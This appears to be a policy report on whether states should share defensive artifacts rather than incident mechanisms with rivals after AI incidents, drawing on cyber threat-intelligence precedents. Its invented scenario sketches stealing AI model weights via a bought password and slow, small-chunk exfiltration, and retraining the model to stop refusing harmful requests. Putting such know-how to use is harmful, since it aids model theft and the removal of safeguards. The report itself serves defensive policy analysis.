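# Sharing Defensive Artifacts Instead of Mechanisms After AI Incidents

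## Artifacts, mechanisms and what a warning can give away

A defensive artifact is something a receiver can use to detect, block or repair a threat without knowing how the threat works. Antivirus companies, for example, send out lists of known malicious files, and their customers can use the lists without learning how those files do damage. In AI policy, the idea applies to what a government should tell a rival after a serious AI incident. The government may have good reason to warn the rival, because the same danger could reach that country next and an accident there could spill back over the border. But a full account of the incident could teach the rival something dangerous or reveal the government's own capabilities.

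Sharing even a pure safety device can change what the recipient is willing to do. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, describes how the United States shared permissive action links, a technology for keeping control over nuclear weapons, with its rival the Soviet Union to lower the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. The United States withheld the same technology from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

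### One theft, two warnings

To illustrate the choice, suppose a criminal group steals the weights of an advanced AI model from a company in State A. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. The group starts renting the model out to fraudsters and hackers. State A expects some of them to attack banks and hospitals in a rival country, State B, and decides to warn it.

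State A could tell State B how the theft happened. The group bought a contractor's password, got into the company's network, and found a flaw in the software that distributes weights among servers. It then copied the files out over three weeks, in compressed pieces too small to set off an alarm. This root-cause explanation of what failed or what someone exploited, and how, is the mechanism of the incident. Engineers in State B could use it to check their own AI companies for the same flaw. They could also use it to attack any company in State A that has not fixed the flaw, and they would know roughly how much data a thief can move without setting off an alarm.

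State A could instead send only what State B needs to recognize the stolen model: values computed from the weight files, a test that identifies the model from its answers, and the addresses of the servers where the group rents it out. Cloud companies in State B could search for copies, and banks could refuse connections from those servers. Nobody could tell from the package how the group got in, so State B could not check its own companies for the flaw, and the package would not help prevent another theft. If State B's intelligence service bought a copy from the criminals, it could also use the test to confirm that the copy was genuine, which State A would not want.

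Detailed incident reports can be risky to share even among allies. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considered what the British and American AI safety institutes should pass to an international network of similar bodies. She put reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies in the most restricted of her three categories. She reasoned that detailed reports could spread knowledge of the companies' weak points and make model theft more likely, but that less detailed ones might still be fit to share. RAND, by contrast, lists incident reporting among the safer subjects for talks with China. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND is discussing how a country runs a reporting scheme, while Thurnherr is discussing what a given report contains.

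### The kinds of artifact

Most of the vocabulary comes from cybersecurity, and it carries over to AI without much strain. The examples below continue the invented theft.

| Artifact | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator of compromise (IoC) | An observable trace of an attack, such as a file hash, a network address or a pattern of actions | The address of a server on which the thieves rent out the model |
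| Hash | A short fixed-length value computed from a file, which changes completely if the file changes at all | The hash of each stolen weight file, for cloud companies to compare with files that customers upload |
| Fingerprint | A measurement of an AI model meant to identify it even after someone has modified it | A set of unusual prompts to which the stolen model gives characteristic answers, even after some retraining |
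| Signature | A machine-readable rule that fires when a known trace appears | A rule that raises an alarm when a program contains a string of text found only in the thieves' software |
| Behavioral indicator | A rule that matches what an attacker or AI agent does, rather than the files or addresses it uses | A rule that flags any account sending weight files out of a network in many small pieces |
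| Blocklist | A list of items to refuse, such as addresses, accounts or hazardous DNA sequences | The accounts through which the group sells access |
| Mitigation | A change that prevents or limits harm, such as a software patch, a setting or a filter on a model | A patch for the software that distributes the weights |

These categories overlap. The server's address is an indicator, a rule that watches for it is a signature, and a firewall that refuses it uses a blocklist. Mitigations are somewhat different because they change the receiver's own systems, and a patch has to change the part that contains the flaw.

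A package of artifacts can be very small. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) describes one that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and private companies put together against APT33, a hacking group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. It held nine file hashes and email subject lines, five internet (IP) addresses and seven domain names, which organizations could search for on their networks and block. In November 2021, American, Australian and British agencies issued a joint advisory on the group with eight more hashes and three more addresses, this time with a thorough account of how the group operates. The agencies wanted to help everyone they were writing to, so they had little to lose by including that account, but a government writing to a rival has to consider more carefully how much to explain.

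### The Pyramid of Pain

Indicators differ greatly in how long they stay useful. The standard way to rank them is the Pyramid of Pain, which the security analyst David Bianco introduced in 2013. Paine and colleagues describe it in their document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. The "pain" is the trouble an attacker must take to change whatever the indicator matches.

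Hashes of malicious files form the base. An attacker can escape one by recompiling the code or making any other trivial change. IP addresses come next, and changing them may mean finding a new provider, or rewriting the software if the address is written into it. Domain names are slightly harder to change. Registering one costs almost nothing, but the attacker has to find a name that is both available and convincing. Above these are the traces an attack leaves on a network or machine, such as the timing of malicious software's contact with its operator. Some of these are outside the attacker's direct control. The fifth level is the attacker's tools. At the top are tactics, techniques and procedures, which cover how an attacker conducts the whole operation, including how they survey a victim's network, how they move from one machine to a more valuable one, and what they do there. To change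 these, an attacker has to work out a new strategy.

Higher indicators are also harder to find. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open community for exchanging threat information, held about 5.5 million hashes of one common type, some 27,000 families of malicious software, and only 631 groups defined by their combination of tactics. (Domain names break the pattern, at nearly 65 million, possibly because some malware generates new ones automatically.)

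But indicators lower down are more precise. Paine and colleagues put the rate of false positives, alarms raised by something harmless, at effectively nil with a sound hash function. A rule based on an indicator further up may also match harmless software. For example, the label that a hacking tool attaches to its web requests can be identical to the one an ordinary program uses. Defenders partly get around this by combining indicators, since two vague ones that appear together are better evidence than either alone.

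The top two levels of the pyramid describe how the attacker performs the attack. The security literature treats this as an advantage, since defenders who trust one another want that information. For a state thinking of warning a rival, it matters most that the higher an indicator sits, the longer it is likely to work and the more a reader can learn from it about carrying out the attack. In the invented theft, the hashes of the weight files become useless once the group converts the files to another format or trains the model a little further. A rule that detects weights leaving a network in small compressed pieces would also work against the next group of thieves, but anyone who reads it learns one way to steal weights and what threshold triggers the alarm.

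The longer an artifact stays useful, the more it tends to reveal, though there are exceptions. Attackers sometimes keep using an indicator they could easily change, and a defender who hasn't blocked it misses an easy chance to stop them. A hash can also reveal more than it seems to. Nobody can compute the file from it, but a receiver who finds a copy of the file elsewhere can use the hash to confirm the match and then analyze the file.

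Paine and colleagues write that an indicator without context "is not much use for network defence", but that context is also part of the explanation. A defender who receives only an address does not know whether to log it, watch it or block it. The address may belong to a cloud provider that reassigns it between customers, or to a legitimate website that the attackers have broken into. To decide, the defender needs to know which group used the address, for what part of the attack, and how recently. Paine and colleagues also report that people who share indicators often remove the context for privacy. They have seen this happen more in large groups and where trust is weak. A rival government would be among the least trusted recipients, so the pressure to remove context, and the resulting loss of usefulness, would be greatest there.

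### Three kinds of leakage

Leakage is what a receiver learns from an artifact beyond what it needs to defend itself. A sender has to worry about revealing hazardous know-how, its own capabilities, and its means of observation. An artifact can leak any one of these without the others.

Hazardous know-how leaks when the receiver can reconstruct the mechanism from the artifact. The time and money this reconstruction takes measure how well the artifact hides the mechanism. If engineers in State B can get from a patch to the flaw in an afternoon, State A might as well have sent the explanation. The patch hides the flaw well enough if they need a year and all the companies in State A have installed it by then.

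In *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Guest and Williams (2024) consider which subjects Americans and Chinese could safely discuss in unofficial talks on AI risk. One of their two concerns is "proliferation", meaning the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. (Dual-use systems can be used for civilian or military ends, or more broadly for good or harmful ones.) Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. This makes models safer but also more useful to whoever owns them.

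A stolen-weights incident fits that definition only loosely, because its mechanism concerns taking a model rather than building one, but Guest and Williams do cover it. They warn that exploitable details of the defenses against proliferation could help others get around those defenses, and they cite a company's method of securing its weights as a likely example. Artifacts may also be risky to share. RAND notes that a test of how well an AI system can carry out cyberattacks could help a developer train that ability into a system. A state that sends a rival a test meant to detect dangerous behavior may therefore be sending material that could be used to train that behavior.

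The sender's capabilities can leak even when the know-how stays hidden. Guest and Williams use the term "unintended capabilities disclosure" for cases where information about the level of a country's offensive or dual-use AI gets out against its government's wishes. Precautions alone can cause this. If a company reveals that it has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous skill, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models could have that skill. They may draw a similar conclusion if the company suddenly tightens its safety measures. Sharing an artifact can also reveal capabilities. Suppose State A sends a filter that blocks requests for help with one obscure step in making a pathogen. State B may learn nothing about the step itself, but it can reasonably suspect that some model in State A was able to help with it.

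It is unclear how much harm this does. Guest and Williams give solid security reasons for caution: a rival could invest in countering a known strength, target a known weakness, or act more boldly once it is less uncertain about what it faces. They are unsure whether disclosure speeds up an arms race, because formal models give conflicting results. In one model, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, but in a later one this happens only where a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of being first. Governments also sometimes disclose capabilities deliberately to build confidence, and Guest and Williams exclude such cases from their definition. A state may decide that a warning is worth issuing even if it lets a rival infer something.

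Their distinction leaves out how the sender got its information, which intelligence services have long worried about revealing. Paine and colleagues list the usual sources of indicators: network records, logs of what a machine has run, samples of malicious software, and the memory of an infected computer. Some attackers keep the address of their control server only in memory, so an analyst has to capture the memory of an infected machine to find it. Analysts can catch others early by watching how they register domain names. A receiver can sometimes work out from an indicator how the sender found it. If State A's package includes a server that has never contacted any machine in State A, then State A must have found it some other way, perhaps through an informer in the group or access to the hosting company. An address the thieves have not yet used would have even fewer possible explanations.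 Neither item would teach State B anything about stealing weights or about State A's AI.

### Two questions for every case

Whether an artifact can stand in for an explanation depends on what the receiver could do with it without an explanation and what the receiver could work out from it. In the invented theft, the hashes let State B find unaltered copies of the model and reveal almost nothing except that the theft happened. The patch would let State B fix the flaw in its own companies' software, but it would also show State B's engineers where to look for the flaw in everyone else's.

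As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a state sending defensive artifacts to a rival after an AI incident. Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a channel for such incidents, but in mid-November it still had no public threshold for an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The evidence on both questions therefore has to come from cybersecurity, biosecurity and the protection of AI models, where people have shared artifacts with receivers they trusted, with receivers they did not trust and, in a few cases, accidentally with the whole world.

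## How well shared indicators work among cyber defenders

Companies, volunteers and governments have exchanged indicators of compromise for years, mostly with people they wanted to help. Their experience shows what shared artifacts can do under good conditions. Indicators are easy to send and can stop attacks automatically, but each collection covers only a small part of the threat, and most participants receive far more indicators than they contribute.

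### The life of one indicator

Paine and colleagues divide an indicator's life into seven stages. Suppose ransomware, which locks an organization's files until the organization pays, infects a hospital's computers. An analyst searches the network logs and finds that every infected computer contacted the same unfamiliar domain (discovery). She checks whether anything legitimate uses the domain, and notes how confident she is in the indicator and what part the domain played in the attack (assessment). She sends it to other hospitals (sharing), and their staff add it to the list of domains their firewalls check for (deployment).

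A week later, a computer at a second hospital tries to reach the domain and the firewall recognizes it (detection). Depending on its settings, the firewall logs the attempt, raises an alarm or blocks the connection (reaction). Investigators there may find another domain or a new file, which starts the cycle again. When the attackers eventually abandon the domain, the hospitals should delete the entry so it does not cause false alarms (retirement).

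Nobody at the second hospital needed to know how the ransomware worked. With a central filter, staff don't need to see the indicator either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service called Protective DNS, which looks up domain names for public bodies and blocks the malicious ones. When the centre adds a domain, the block covers more than 925 organizations. In 2021 the service blocked over 160 million of 602 billion lookups, though one infected machine can account for many of the blocked lookups.

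Sharing on this scale requires a common format, usually STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a machine-readable language for threat information. A STIX record can hold the indicator, the dates it is valid, the sender's confidence in it, and links to records about the malware or the group behind it. A companion standard, TAXII, governs how servers exchange the records. The descriptive fields are optional, so a sender can supply a domain used in an attack and leave out how the attack worked. A government could therefore use STIX to send a rival an artifact without the mechanism.

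Senders also attach a label from the Traffic Light Protocol to show who may see the information. Red restricts it to the people in the original exchange. Amber restricts it to the receiver's organization and, in the looser of two versions, its clients. Green allows the wider community to see it, and clear allows anyone. Nothing technical enforces these labels, so they protect the sender only if the receiver respects them.

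### How much of the threat the feeds catch

Many security teams subscribe to feeds, regularly updated lists of indicators. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes, some free and some paid, using data collected hourly from December 2017 to July 2018. To measure coverage, they got an independent list of attackers from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these, so a machine that contacts many of them is probably scanning the internet for targets.

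Over three months, the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. The scanner feeds combined contained 1.7% of them. They contained only around 10% even of the scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. This is a weak test of how well feeds catch dangerous attackers, since many scanners never break into anything, but no comparable census exists for ransomware groups or spies.

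The feeds also overlapped little. In the categories for malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), exploits and spam, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. Nearly all the file hashes also appeared in only one feed. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among the address feeds in data from 2016.

Even expensive threat feeds can have little in common. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors, in a market where such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, but on average only 2.5% of the file hashes, 2.8% of the IP addresses and 4.0% of the domain names they listed for those groups appeared in both feeds. The vendors' different names for the groups may explain some of the gap, since the researchers could match only about 30% of all indicators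 to a common name. But overlap was also low when they compared five months of both feeds regardless of group. One vendor had 13% of the other's indicators, and the other had 1.3% of the first's.

Low overlap is partly encouraging for a state considering a warning, because if companies tracking the same group see mostly different traces, much of what State A sends is likely to be new to State B. But the package will probably contain only a fraction of the addresses and files the attackers use.

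Feeds also contain mistakes. Li and colleagues found that 21 of the 47 address feeds listed at least one address belonging to a popular website, including Bing, Dropbox and GitHub. A company that automatically blocked everything on those feeds could have blocked its own staff from those sites. Many entries carried only a label such as "malicious" or "suspicious", so receivers couldn't judge whether blocking them was sensible. STIX doesn't fix this, because it standardizes the layout of a record more than the meaning of its words.

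### Why friendly parties share so little

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition had unusually good conditions for sharing. A security specialist founded it in March 2020 to counter criminals exploiting the pandemic, and companies that normally compete agreed to help. Within three months it had more than 4,000 members, and anyone could download its blocklist.

Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition to study it (*Helping hands*, 2022). Of the 738 people in its main group for submitting indicators, 47 submitted any, and ten of them made 90% of the contributions. By May 2020, computers at more than 60,000 internet addresses were using the blocklist.

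Only about 5% of the domains that members submitted reached the coalition's list. Because the coalition couldn't trust strangers, it checked submissions against VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of dozens of security scanners. It accepted a domain automatically if ten or more scanners flagged it, dropped it if fewer than four did, and left the rest to a small pool of volunteers who probably could not keep up. The rule kept false positives low but excluded threats that few others had noticed. The list filled up with ordinary phishing, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of it concerned COVID-19.

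A state receiving unexplained indicators from a rival would face the same difficulty. It would have good reason to check them before blocking anything, but it could not verify indicators of a new threat by looking for other reports of them.

The list nevertheless helped most with its few pandemic-related domains. Bouwman and colleagues found that existing defenses had already caught 58.4% of all the domains by the time the coalition listed them, but only 25.1% of the pandemic-related ones. Sharing added more when the threat was specific and recent, as it might be after an AI incident.

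The US government's program, which had a law and a budget behind it, also came to depend on a few contributors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 so that federal agencies, companies and foreign partners could exchange indicators for free. Its use rose until 2020 and then collapsed, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

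| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Volume fell in 2022 mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing, after having supplied about 9 million items. The agency stopped because of unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Volume recovered in 2024 mainly because of one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one. In an earlier audit, published in 2024, the inspector general partly blamed the loss of participants on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them, according to the news site The Record. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made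 limited progress in improving the quality of its threat information in 2019 and 2020, even though participation was still rising.

It is hard to tell how much protection the program provided. Participants who spoke to the auditors for the 2025 report called it useful, but only ten of the 135 approached gave feedback.

CISA officials gave the auditors several reasons for the reluctance to contribute. Some federal agencies wanted to share only within the government or their own sector. Others did not want to spend staff time preparing data for outsiders, or thought they had nothing valuable to offer. The inspectors general of several departments were somewhat more favorable in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). They judged that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, although the Department of Commerce shared only when required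 to.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold indicators, since finding them costs money and free copies undercut sales. Many sharing groups therefore require members to contribute, which excludes those with nothing to give. Vendors also vet their customers, because attackers who obtained a feed could see which of their servers defenders had found and replace them. A state would have the same worry about sharing with a rival if it suspected the rival of contact with the attackers.

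Keeping indicators secret can make them expensive to share. In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of companies that run critical infrastructure. In 2024 it shared none, because it had decided that the results didn't justify the cost of the technology and staff required.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator helps if it arrives in time, the receiver has a sensor that can detect it, the attacker has not changed it, and it includes enough context to act on.

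An organization needs the right sensor to use even an accurate indicator. A file hash doesn't help an organization that can't inspect the files on its machines, and some internet-connected devices can't run security software. The organization can still use a shared domain or IP address to protect those devices by watching for it where traffic leaves the network, though attackers can make this harder by encrypting their DNS lookups. The receiver's tools must also accept the indicator's format. CISA officials told DHS OIG that inconsistent support for the latest version of STIX stopped some agencies from loading shared indicators into their security products. In the invented theft, hashes of the stolen weights would help only if State B's cloud companies could compute hashes of the files their customers store.

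The delay before an indicator is listed varies widely. Most of the scanner feeds that Li and colleagues tested typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope first detected it, and the slowest took almost nine days. When the two commercial vendors in the 2020 study listed the same indicator, the second vendor did so on average more than a month after the first, although this average is based on only 44 indicators. A late indicator can still help a defender who has kept old logs, because searching them may reveal that an intruder got in weeks ago.

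How long attackers keep using the same infrastructure is harder to measure. Li and colleagues found that three of the malware feeds they studied had more than 40% of their addresses in common with their own lists from two years earlier, while all but one of the botnet feeds had none. This overlap may partly reflect a failure to remove outdated entries, since one of the three malware feeds kept over 99% of its addresses listed for the whole measurement period. By contrast, Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 domains within four hours of the COVID-19 coalition listing them and found that 71% were already unavailable.

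Some malware changes its addresses by design. Flubot, which infects Android phones, uses an algorithm to generate 25,000 possible domain names a month for contacting its operators. A defender who extracts the algorithm can compute the same names. The defender could then share only the domains and keep this part of the mechanism private, but would have to keep sending new lists.

The measurements of delay and lifetime all date from 2020 or earlier, before capable AI agents could rewrite malware and rent new servers for attackers. These agents probably shorten the life of hashes and addresses most, because those were already the easiest to change, but the studies cannot show by how much. Even without AI, there was little evidence on whether sharing threat data helps stop attacks. Jin, Kim and colleagues, who collected about 6 million STIX records from public sources, noted that few studies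 had examined the question.

Users of paid feeds seem to miss context most when they don't get it. In a 2020 study, Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, all of whom valued information that helped them understand and explain an alarm. A manager at a company that runs security for others described phoning a customer at two in the morning about what turned out to be a false positive, then having to explain why the product had raised the alarm. Eight of the 14 described sending questions to the vendor's analysts. Many preferred small, carefully checked feeds because these wasted less of their analysts' time, and they worried surprisingly little about the attacks such feeds might miss.

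State B could not count on getting answers to its questions, so State A would have to decide in advance what context to include. It could include a date, a confidence level and a recommended response without revealing how the attack works. The indicator's role in the attack is harder to include safely. For example, telling State B that a server collects stolen files describes a step of the attack.

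## The malware-indicator exchange between the United States and Russia

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed that their governments would regularly send each other technical indicators of malware. This is the closest precedent for a state passing defensive artifacts to a rival. Officials had been planning such exchanges since at least 2011, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S., Russia Work to Expand Cooperation in Cyberspace* (2011). The agreement shows that rivals can settle on terms for sharing artifacts, but it is much harder to establish whether the two governments shared many.

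### Four channels, one of them for artifacts

Both governments worried that one might mistake a hacker's work for an attack by the other. They set up four channels, which the White House described in a fact sheet, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* (2013).

| Channel | Who was at each end | What it was meant to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Link between computer emergency response teams | The national offices that handle cyber incidents | Indicators of malware, on a continuing basis |
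| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The US State Department and the Russian Ministry of Defense | Formal questions about serious incidents |
| Secure phone line | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Conversation during a crisis |
| Working group | Officials from both governments | Discussion of new threats and joint measures |

Only the link between the emergency response teams was meant for sharing artifacts. The data would include the IP addresses of networks that hosted malicious activity but no personal information, according to a press report reposted by the blog El Derecho del Ciberespacio (2013).

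The teams were to exchange indicators of threats that seemed to come from each other's territory. An address from the American team would therefore often belong to a machine in Russia. The Russian team could block the address, and it could also find the machine's owner and have the machine cleaned or disconnected. But if a Russian intelligence service controlled the machine, its operators would learn from the indicator that they needed to move elsewhere.

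Washington and Moscow created the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 to lower the risk of an accidental nuclear war. Staff are on duty around the clock and test the line every two hours (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). The link sends email and attachments, according to NBC Philadelphia, so it could also carry artifacts, although the two governments had adopted it for asking questions.

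### What the two governments exchanged

Neither government appears to have said how many indicators the emergency response teams exchanged, published an example, or described what a recipient did with one. It is unclear whether the teams exchanged anything in the first few years. American officials said in 2016 that the administration had never used the "cyber line" before. The specialist blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) pointed out that this could mean either that the president had never sent a message that way or that nobody had used the system at all.

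The working group might have produced such a record, but it met only once, in Washington on November 21 and 22, 2013. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* says the officials discussed how to carry out the June measures, along with crime, defense and norms for state behavior online. It gives no figures and describes only one measure, the use of the nuclear centers.

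The group was due to meet in Russia the following year. Instead, the Obama administration froze the presidential commission, including the working group, over the conflict in Ukraine, in which Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, recounts this history. The channels formally survived. In April 2016 a senior American official told CNN (2016) that the crisis hotline was still in force, and officials from both countries met in Geneva that month to review the 2013 measures. In *Cyber Space* (2018), a memo on relations between the two countries, the Russian journalist Elena Chernenko noted that all three communication channels still existed but that there was little information about how well they worked.

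The best-documented exchange of technical data went through the nuclear centers. On October 31, 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side, and found only three substantive. The first message referred to the theft of emails from American political organizations, which Washington had publicly blamed on the Russian government, and to the scanning of state election systems. The United States then sent more technical information about the malicious activity. Moscow denied any connection and said it had also been a victim of some of the same activity.

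Russian officials describe a more cooperative exchange. Nikolai Murashov, deputy head of Russia's computer incident center, said that his staff analyzed the American data and sent back an "exhaustive answer" before Donald Trump took office in January 2017. He offered to publish the correspondence if Washington agreed, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Is Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election 'Interference'* (2018). The committee did not publish the technical information, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would have been enough for an honest investigation.

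The United States was sending artifacts to the government it suspected of the attack. Russia could have used them to look for the culprits if it was innocent, but if it was guilty, it would have learned which of its activities the Americans had detected and could still have denied everything without consequence. Susan Rice, the US national security adviser at the time, told the committee that using the line answered a frequent Russian complaint that Washington was not raising such matters through the proper channels. The data therefore served largely to support an accusation, and the exchange is weak evidence of how Russia would have treated indicators of a threat to both countries.

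Cyber traffic on the nuclear centers' link stayed light after that. Figures from the American center's director, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov reproduce, show 26 cyber notices sent and received from 2017 to 2022, compared with almost 12,900 under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The 26 also include notices to and from members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a body of more than 50 states. These figures do not cover the link between the emergency response teams.

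### The brief revival of 2021

Technical exchange may have resumed for a few months in 2021. After ransomware attacks on American companies, Putin and Joe Biden agreed at a summit in June to start consultations on cybersecurity. Putin complained at the summit that Russia had answered every American request in depth while the United States had ignored all of Russia's. PIR Center, citing an article by Chernenko in the newspaper Kommersant, reports that by September the two countries had revived the line between their emergency response teams and could use it to exchange information about attacks. No public American confirmation has surfaced. Interfax's *Russia, U.S. conducting cybersecurity dialogue* (2021) reports that in November the Kremlin's spokesman confirmed that both sides were sending enquiries but said the details could not be made public.

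The clearest result came from information about a suspect rather than from malware indicators. In January 2022 Russia arrested several members of REvil, a ransomware gang. Russia's security service said it had acted on a request from American authorities, who had told it about the gang's leader and his part in attacks on foreign technology companies. The two countries had also resumed work under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases. Police need evidence about people to make arrests, and the 2013 arrangement had deliberately excluded personal information from the indicators.

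Some observers thought even this cooperation gave too much away. In *Giving the Kremlin a Cybergift*, the Russian investigative journalists Soldatov and Borogan (2021) called it an American gift to Russia and its hackers.

The exchange ended with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2022, Oleg Khramov, who led the Russian side, said the White House had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel (TASS, *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). In December 2025, he said cooperation against cybercriminals could resume if Washington wanted it, so it had evidently not resumed by then (Interfax, *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington*, 2025).

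### The Grizzly Steppe list

Much more is known about a list of indicators that the United States published. On December 29, 2016, two months after the first hotline message, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI released a report on Grizzly Steppe, their name for hacking by Russian intelligence services. They wanted network defenders to search for traces of the hackers. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes the material as declassified technical information on the hackers' tools, tactics and infrastructure.

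The 13-page report explained in general terms how two hacking groups had broken into an American political party, mainly by sending deceptive emails, and gave standard security advice. The indicators came in separate files that security software could read, and included 876 IP addresses and some domain names and file hashes. The report also contained a signature for a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control a web server through a browser.

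Security specialists soon found that many of the addresses were of little use. The security company Wordfence calculated that about 15% were exit nodes of Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through a series of volunteers' computers. A website sees only the address of the last computer, the exit node, which a hacker can share with journalists and people avoiding advertisers. The journalist Micah Lee, writing in The Intercept, also counted addresses that had been exit nodes in the previous few years and found at least 367, or 42% of the list.

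Russian hackers may well have used every one of these addresses, but so did many other people, and a defender could not tell from a match who had connected. Other addresses belonged to hosting companies that reassign servers between customers, yet the list generally included no dates. It also did not explain what each address had been used for. That information matters because a connection from an exit node to a public website is ordinary, while an office computer contacting a server that hackers use to control infected machines is an emergency.

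Robert M. Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, added that the agencies had mixed newly declassified data with data that private companies had already published, without marking which was which. Defenders could not tell which entries deserved more trust or which they had already checked.

The agencies had advised organizations to add the addresses to a watchlist and review the traffic, and had warned that some of it might be legitimate. But the warning applied to the list as a whole, so it did not help an analyst decide whether a particular match was harmless.

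The signature for the web shell was more precise, and it also revealed more. Wordfence ran it against its own records of attacks on websites and found the complete program within about a day. The program was an old version of a tool that anyone could download from a website whose makers said they were Ukrainian. The discovery did no harm because the tool was already public, but it shows how a receiver with a large collection of malware can use a signature to find the program it detects. The tool's public availability also made the signature weak evidence of Russian involvement, since any criminal could have used the same tool.

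### The false alarm in Vermont

The day after the release, Burlington Electric, a city-owned utility in Vermont, checked its computers against the indicators. It found a match on one laptop and reported it to the federal government. That evening the Washington Post reported, citing American officials, that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a Vermont utility. The state's governor condemned Putin for trying to hack the grid.

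The utility then explained that the laptop was not connected to the systems that run the grid, and the newspaper corrected its story. On January 2 the newspaper reported that investigators had found no sign that Russia had targeted the utility. An employee had opened his Yahoo email, and his computer had connected to one of the listed addresses. Officials told the utility that computers elsewhere in the country were connecting to the same address.

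The indicator worked as designed, since the laptop had contacted an address on the list. But within about a day, people wrongly took that match on one laptop as proof of a Russian attack on the national grid. They had no information about that particular address, so they relied on the only context they had, which was the report's title, "Russian Malicious Cyber Activity".

The agencies could have prevented this by marking the Tor exit nodes and shared servers and dating each entry. Neither step would have taught anyone how to hack. Dates carry some risk, because they can show the hackers how long someone has been watching them.

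In February 2017 the Department of Homeland Security published a second report to correct the first. It added signatures for several of the hackers' tools and arranged its analysis by the stages of an attack. This gave defenders much better material, partly by explaining more about how the hackers operated. The United States could accept that disclosure because it was describing a rival's methods to its own defenders.

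A similar false alarm could do more damage between rivals. In the invented theft, suppose one server on State A's list belongs to a cloud company in State A that also hosts ordinary business software. A bank in State B finds that its computers contact the server every day. If the list labels the address only as part of an attack, officials in State B may misread a warning that was meant to prevent misunderstanding, and conclude that the attack has reached their banks or that State A is behind it.

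## Microsoft's early warnings to Chinese security companies

Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the patches, so that they can prepare protections for their customers. At least a dozen of these companies are Chinese. Technical warnings have therefore passed between political rivals every month for years, although they come from a company rather than a state. After a suspected leak in 2025, Microsoft began giving some recipients much less detail. A sender can use this approach to keep warning recipients it no longer trusts with an explanation.

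### How members turn an explanation into a signature

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can study a new patch to find the flaw it fixes, and many organizations take days or weeks to install it. A security company can protect those organizations in the meantime by blocking attempts to exploit the flaw, but it has to understand the flaw first. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, Microsoft saw defenders and attackers racing to analyze its updates and created the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give defenders a head start.

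Members of the program get much of the mechanism behind a flaw. When Microsoft announced the program, *Microsoft Prepares Patch Tuesday Program for Security Vendors* (Prince, 2008) reported that members would learn what conditions an attack required and how to identify the flaw. They have also received step-by-step instructions for triggering flaws and, in some cases, proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it.

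A flaw in SharePoint, which organizations use to store and share documents, shows how a company might use this material. Hackers exploited the flaw in 2025 by sending a specially built web request to a part of SharePoint called ToolPane. A security company with proof-of-concept code for such an attack can run it against a test server, record the request, and look for features that any attack on the flaw must have. It then writes a rule to block requests with those features, runs the code again to check that the rule works, and tests it on ordinary traffic for false positives. Its customers receive only the finished rule, inside a security product.

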